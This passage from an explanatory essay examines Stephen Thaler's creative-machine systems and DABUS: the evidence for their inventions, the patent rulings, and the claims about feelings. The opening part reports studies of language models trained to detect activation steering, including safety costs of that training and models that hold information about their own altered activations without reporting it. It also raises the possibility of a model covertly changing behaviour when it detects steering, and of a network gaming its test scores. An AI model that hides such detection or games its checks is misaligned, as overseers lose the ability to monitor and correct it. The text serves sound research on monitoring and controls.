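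Detection also depended on the strength and direction of the vector. For Gemma, the detection rate rose from almost zero at a strength of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Vectors made by other methods were easy to detect if they pointed in nearly the same direction as those used in training, and hard otherwise. The models had learned to recognise a family of directions rather than unusual activity in general.

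Knowing about the steering didn't help the models resist it. Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of them towards wrong answers to factual questions:

| Model | Steering detected, before and after training | Steered to the wrong answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% → 90.8% | 14.1% → 39.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% → 95.5% | 21.2% → 34.8% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% → 50.0% | 33.0% → 45.6% |
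| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% → 43.3% | 33.0% → 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% → 85.5% | 24.2% → 28.6% |

Part of the increase arose because strong steering often made the original models too incoherent to give a clear answer, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong one. But the training itself also did damage. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B's compliance with harmful requests rose from 1% to 23%. Gemma's score on grade-school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the training's effect by a tenth raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection.

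Models without such training seem much less able to report changes to their activations. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal activity of eight models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers had an AUROC of 0.5007, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Yet in the two models where Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the changes, linear probes detected the changes from the same activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. One model always gave the same answer but was less confident when its activations had changed, and its confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.647.

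The models therefore had the information even though they didn't report it. Larger models may be different. Ferrara cites work by Jack Lindsey in which Claude models sometimes noticed a concept he had added to their activations. None of these experiments shows a model secretly changing its behaviour because it detected steering, but they make it unsafe to assume that models can't detect it.

### Controls for the whole loop

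A sham intervention repeats the entire procedure without changing the network. In Ferrara's tests, shams revealed models that would report a change every time. Such a model correctly identifies all the real interventions, but it also reports a change in every sham, so its answers give no information about whether the network was changed.

The same control would show whether a thalamobot's commands have any effect. Suppose it raises the noise after 100 unproductive periods and a good chain follows in 20 cases, but a good chain also follows 18 of 100 sham commands, which leave the noise alone. The added noise may then have contributed only two chains, a difference small enough to be chance. A supervisory processor should choose at random which commands to replace with shams, because otherwise the two groups may differ from the start.

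Comparison with a sham intervention can't show whether the choice of intervention matters, since any disturbance might have the same effect. Testing this requires comparison with random interventions. Matching them by size isn't enough, because a random vector may disrupt a network much less than a meaningful vector of the same length. Ferrara tried to match the disruption instead, but managed this for only one of the eight models. The equivalent test for a thalamobot would be to strengthen some chains at random and check whether the chains its critic chose are more useful.

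Engineers also need to test a monitor by introducing a harmless fault and checking that the reading rises, both when they install it and at regular intervals afterwards. Such a test would probably have revealed that the probe in Zhou and Tao's experiment was reading the wrong position. It would also show whether a frozen reference filter still works after the network has changed.

Tests of behaviour have to stay independent of the feedback loop. If the supervisory processor uses the test results to decide what to reinforce, those results become another score that the network can learn to satisfy. The tests also need to include enough cases to detect rare failures. A network that passes all 128 tests in a set could still have a true failure rate as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure.

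Limiting how strongly and how often the processor intervenes reduces the harm when all other safeguards fail. When Eshraghi and colleagues steered only a fifth of the tokens, chosen by their controller, the text's perplexity was 22.8, about the same as without steering. When they steered four-fifths, it was 26.5, still far lower than when they steered every token. But steering fewer tokens also changes the model's behaviour less, so a strict limit may leave the original problem partly uncorrected.

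Limiting the steering doesn't make an unstable loop stable. The guarantee that Eshraghi and colleagues derived for their controller applies only while the probability of steering stays strictly between 0 and 1. In the earlier example with two steps of delay, keeping the noise between 0.04 and 0.12 would stop the swings from growing, but the noise would still swing between those limits. To make it settle, the processor would need more recent readings or a smaller k.

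## What has been shown about Thaler's systems

Thaler claims that his machines work as he describes, that they have invented useful things, and that the latest one, DABUS, has feelings. Visitors have seen the equipment, and one of the products is a well-known toothbrush. But the people who vouch for how the machines produced their ideas are mostly Thaler and people who have worked with him.

### What Thaler reports having run

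Thaler's 2015 application describes two tests in enough detail to examine: the rhythm measurements, whose straight-line graph follows from his formula, and the camera experiment with 10,000 byte-copying modules. It is less clear whether he tested the melody system. He writes that the modules "may be allowed" to learn melodies, which sounds like a proposal, but then describes how often their chains form loops, as if he had observed it.

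The task in the camera experiment was easy. There are only 256 possible bytes, so if each module stored one byte, about 39 of the 10,000 modules stored each byte. Those modules would have the lowest errors when that byte arrived, and the thalamobot only had to learn where they were on the screen. Even if the camera misread many of their patches, the thalamobot could still identify the byte from the rest. A program could do the same job with a table of 256 rows, one for each byte, and no modules, screen or camera. Thaler gives no error rate and no comparison with a simpler method. At most, the experiment shows that a second machine can use a camera to identify which familiar input the generator received.

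It also doesn't test his main reason for using a second machine, that a monitor on the generator's own computer misses valuable patterns. To test that, he could run the same generator with the same noise three times, with the monitor on the same computer, on a second computer connected by cable, and on a second computer with a camera. He would plant known chains at known times, count how many each monitor found and how many false alarms it raised, and measure how much it slowed the generator. If the three monitors found 60, 90 and 80 of 100 planted chains, the second computer would have helped, but the camera would have been worse than the cable. Without the cable version, he would mistakenly attribute the second computer's benefit to the camera.

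Neither Thaler's application nor Imagination Engines' account of DABUS mentions an independent replication or a score on a public benchmark. In *The inventor who fell in love with his AI*, Weber describes visiting Thaler's office in St Louis, where he saw four computer towers, screens with red lines moving across them, and a camera that filmed the screens and fed the pictures back into the system. So the optical link exists, but a visitor can't tell by watching whether it leads to better ideas.

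Weber also reports that DABUS returned 1% a day from trading shares, without real money. At that rate, $1,000 would grow to more than $12,000 in a year of 252 trading days. This is far beyond what professional investors achieve, so the claim needs an audited record. Weber also says DABUS detected prostate cancer from urine samples with over 95% accuracy, but doesn't give the number of samples or the share that came from patients with cancer. High accuracy means little if that share was small.

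Support for the general idea of using noise is easier to find. In stltoday's *Computer Creativity Machine simulates the human brain* (2004), the computer scientist Robert Kozma argued that rule-based systems are too rigid to be creative, and the neurobiologist Walter Freeman said that noise helps brains adapt to new situations. Kozma was building a robot dog on similar principles, which Thaler considered derivative of his own work. Thaler also suspects that generative adversarial networks, a successful family of image generators that pair a generator with a critic, infringed his patent. Even if he is right, their success doesn't validate his monitor, because the critic's output is used to train the generator, and no monitor adjusts the noise when the generator stops producing new ideas.

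### The toothbrush, the songs and the hard materials

Most of the inventions in press reports come from the Creativity Machine, Thaler's name for his earlier pairing of one generator with one critic. The Oral-B CrossAction toothbrush has the best outside evidence, a Gillette contract Thaler showed Weber under which a Creativity Machine contributed to the design. According to stltoday, two networks analyzed the design and performance of toothbrushes, and an exchange between them produced the idea of crossing the bristles.

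Imagination Engines claims less for this project than the newspaper did. It says the problem was "already half solved" in 1996, because people had used bristles on a handle for centuries. The machine varied the number, grouping, angle and stiffness of the bristles within limits. Somebody had to choose those properties and provide the examples and performance data. Varying the angle made crossed bristles one of the possible designs, so the machine may have picked a good option from a set that people had defined. If each of the four properties had ten settings, there would be 10,000 combinations, and the critic could have scored them all without a noisy generator. The contract shows that Gillette wanted the machine's help, but it doesn't show how much of the final design came from the machine.

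The music depended even more on human choices. In one weekend, a Creativity Machine learned a selection of Thaler's favourite hits from three decades and wrote 11,000 songs. Thaler told stltoday that some were good and compared others to paintings of dogs playing poker. A few good songs out of 11,000 are weak evidence of the machine's ability, because a much cruder program that wrote one good song in every 100 attempts would produce about 110. A fair test would mix the machine's songs with random recombinations of the same hits and have listeners rate them without knowing which were which.

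For the materials, Thaler trained a network on diamond and some other very hard substances, then disturbed its connections. The network proposed some known materials that he had left out of the training, along with some new ones. The known materials are useful evidence that the network could go beyond its examples, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many proposals it made. Ten correct answers among 20 proposals would be much more impressive than ten among 100,000, which could be luck. The newspaper credits the machine with discovering substances harder than diamond, but doesn't name anyone who made one and measured its hardness.

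Thaler's first example of machine creativity dates from the late 1980s, when he trained a network on Christmas carols and then destroyed its connections, and it produced a new line. *The Emerging Intelligence and Its Critical Look at Us* (Thaler, 1998) gives the line as "All men go to good earth". By 2004 the line had an added ending about an eternal silent night, and the date was Christmas Eve 1989. Weber dates the event to Christmas Eve 1988. Thaler may have shortened the line in 1998, and the dates may differ because someone misremembered. But without a saved log, readers can't tell what the network wrote or how much garbled text came with it. Thaler himself acted as the critic, calling the phrase "rational and profound".

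His robot cockroach is easier to judge because its success doesn't depend on taste. Its legs move at random at first, and it learns which movements bring it closer to a sonar beacon. stltoday reported that it learned to scuttle towards the beacon within a few seconds. This plausibly demonstrates learning by trial and error, but the newspaper doesn't compare it with other methods, and the robot as described wouldn't need a monitor that reads internal activity.

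The witnesses quoted in the newspaper also had connections to Thaler. Rusty Miller, a government contractor at General Dynamics, called the machine "Thomas Edison in a box", and the reporter described him as one of Thaler's chief cheerleaders. Lloyd Reshard worked at an Air Force laboratory that was developing the technology with Thaler. He saw great potential in it but said there was no software package that others could buy and apply to their own problems. The lack of such a package would have made independent testing difficult.

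### The food container and the flashing beacon

The two inventions credited to DABUS date from 2018. One is a food container with a fractal shape, in which similar folds repeat at ever smaller scales, and the other is the emergency light that flashes irregularly. Weber quotes part of the output behind the container. It begins "Food drink in fractal bottle" and then lists a larger surface area, faster heat transfer, convenience and pleasure. This matches Thaler's description of DABUS, in which a chain of concepts sets off a chain of expected benefits. But the quoted words don't give the container's dimensions, material or exact shape, so somebody had to work those out before it could become a product.

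The beacon's rhythm comes from a theory Thaler published in 2014 about how noisy networks produce new patterns. DABUS could have combined that theory with a lamp only if it had learned something about the theory, in which case a person had already supplied the main idea.

Thaler says that he hadn't asked DABUS to invent a product and that it would be dishonest to name himself as the inventor. According to Managing IP's *‘DABUS’*, the patent offices also heard that DABUS had recognised the novelty of its idea before any person did. This claim could be tested with a dated log of everything DABUS produced, the score it gave each item, and when somebody first read the results. The log would have to include the failures, because DABUS generates "a lot of drivel", in Weber's words, and if people read thousands of phrases and kept two, they did much of the selection that the critic was meant to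 do. In 2021, a committee of epi, the professional body for European patent attorneys, complained that nobody had explained the machine's contribution and that it appeared spurious.

Thaler's supporters at the Artificial Inventor Project, the lawyers who filed the applications with him, argue that a person who takes credit for a machine's work is unfair to other human inventors. Their argument is about how the law should treat machines that invent, so it could be right even if DABUS isn't one of them.

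Some scholars doubt that any current machine invents by itself. In *'AI-Generated Inventions'* (2020), Daria Kim argues that neural networks need detailed human instructions that determine how they get from inputs to outputs. She considers it artificial to separate human ingenuity from the machine's as long as people tell computers how to solve a problem. Kim, Drexl and colleagues add in *Artificial Intelligence Systems as Inventors?* (2021) that these methods work without special adjustment only on a narrow range of routine tasks. They also cite the patent scholar Joseph Straus, who concluded that the facts Thaler offered don't seem to support his claim about DABUS.

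Kim's argument doesn't prove that Thaler thought of the container himself. People can write a chess program without foreseeing its best moves, and DABUS could in principle have made a connection that Thaler hadn't. But her argument does make the missing details important. Without knowing who chose the concepts that the modules learned, how often Thaler adjusted the system and who selected the outputs, nobody can tell whether the machine invented something or a person invented it using the machine.

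Courts and patent offices have mostly refused to accept DABUS as an inventor. South Africa granted a patent in 2021, but its patent office doesn't examine applications before registering them. An Australian judge ruled for Thaler the same year, but a higher court overturned the decision in 2022. Thaler also lost at the European Patent Office's appeal board in 2021, the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit in 2022 and the UK Supreme Court in 2023. Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted a form with additional information about how the invention arose, a decision that Kim (2025), in *The Illusory Standard of Significant Human Contribution to AI-Assisted Inventions*, considers superficial. In June 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court refused to let Thaler name DABUS as the inventor but allowed the application to proceed with Thaler as the inventor. None of these rulings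 shows whether DABUS works, because a court that accepts only people as inventors would reject it either way. Even the Australian judge who ruled for Thaler decided only a question of law, as Kim and colleagues point out, and nobody had verified what DABUS could do.

### Whether chains of modules can feel

Thaler has claimed for decades that his networks could be conscious. In 1998 he argued from the premise that every feeling is a pattern of activity among neurons. A network can learn to associate any pattern with any other, so he proposed training one to respond to the noise in other networks with a pattern that stands for a sense of being alive. He concluded that such a simulation would be conscious, and that anyone who doubted it could "just ask it". But a one-line program can print "I am conscious", so an answer a network was trained to give is poor evidence of consciousness.

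Thaler's later argument relies on the second chain of modules, which forms in reaction to an idea. In the 2015 application, which cites his 2014 paper for this point, he compares a chain of stressful memories to a reaction that makes a person sweat, and a chain of positive memories to a reaction that brings pleasure. He claims that the whole chain means more than any single memory in it, and he likens this to the private quality of a feeling. In a 2021 paper, he suggested that networks of this kind might lead to general artificial intelligence with feelings.

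The application describes artificial consciousness only as a theoretical possibility, but Imagination Engines' *The Recent Leap from Conscious to Sentient Machines* presents DABUS as part of an approach that already develops subjective feelings. Nordberg's *Creative machines* quotes Thaler's claim that such a system can reproduce every aspect of human cognition, including consciousness.

Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who studies consciousness, looked through Thaler's website for Weber and replied, "My BS detectors scream." He also argues that consciousness is about being rather than doing, so a machine's performance can't establish it. Andreas Mershin, an MIT physicist who works with Thaler on cancer detection, thinks the claims about consciousness distract from the technology's real value. Thaler responds that people are machines too. He conceded to Weber that he might be projecting himself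 onto DABUS, then said that some people don't seem conscious to him either.

The disagreement is about whether a state that functions as a feeling is therefore a feeling. Many philosophers think something like this is true, and if they are right, Koch's distinction between being and doing doesn't settle it. But Thaler needs more than this general view. A short program could compare its current state with a stored list of good and bad outcomes and adjust its noise and learning rate accordingly. It would then react to its own "ideas" and act on the reaction. Thaler has to accept that this program feels something or explain what DABUS has that the program lacks. Size and complexity are possible answers, but he would have to say how much is enough and why.

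Thaler would also have to show that the reactions help DABUS choose better ideas. An engineer could test this by blocking the second chains from forming and checking whether DABUS then chose worse ideas. If its choices didn't change, the reactions would have no influence on them, and the comparison with human emotion would fail. If its choices got worse, that would show the reactions help it choose, but Koch could still deny that DABUS feels anything.
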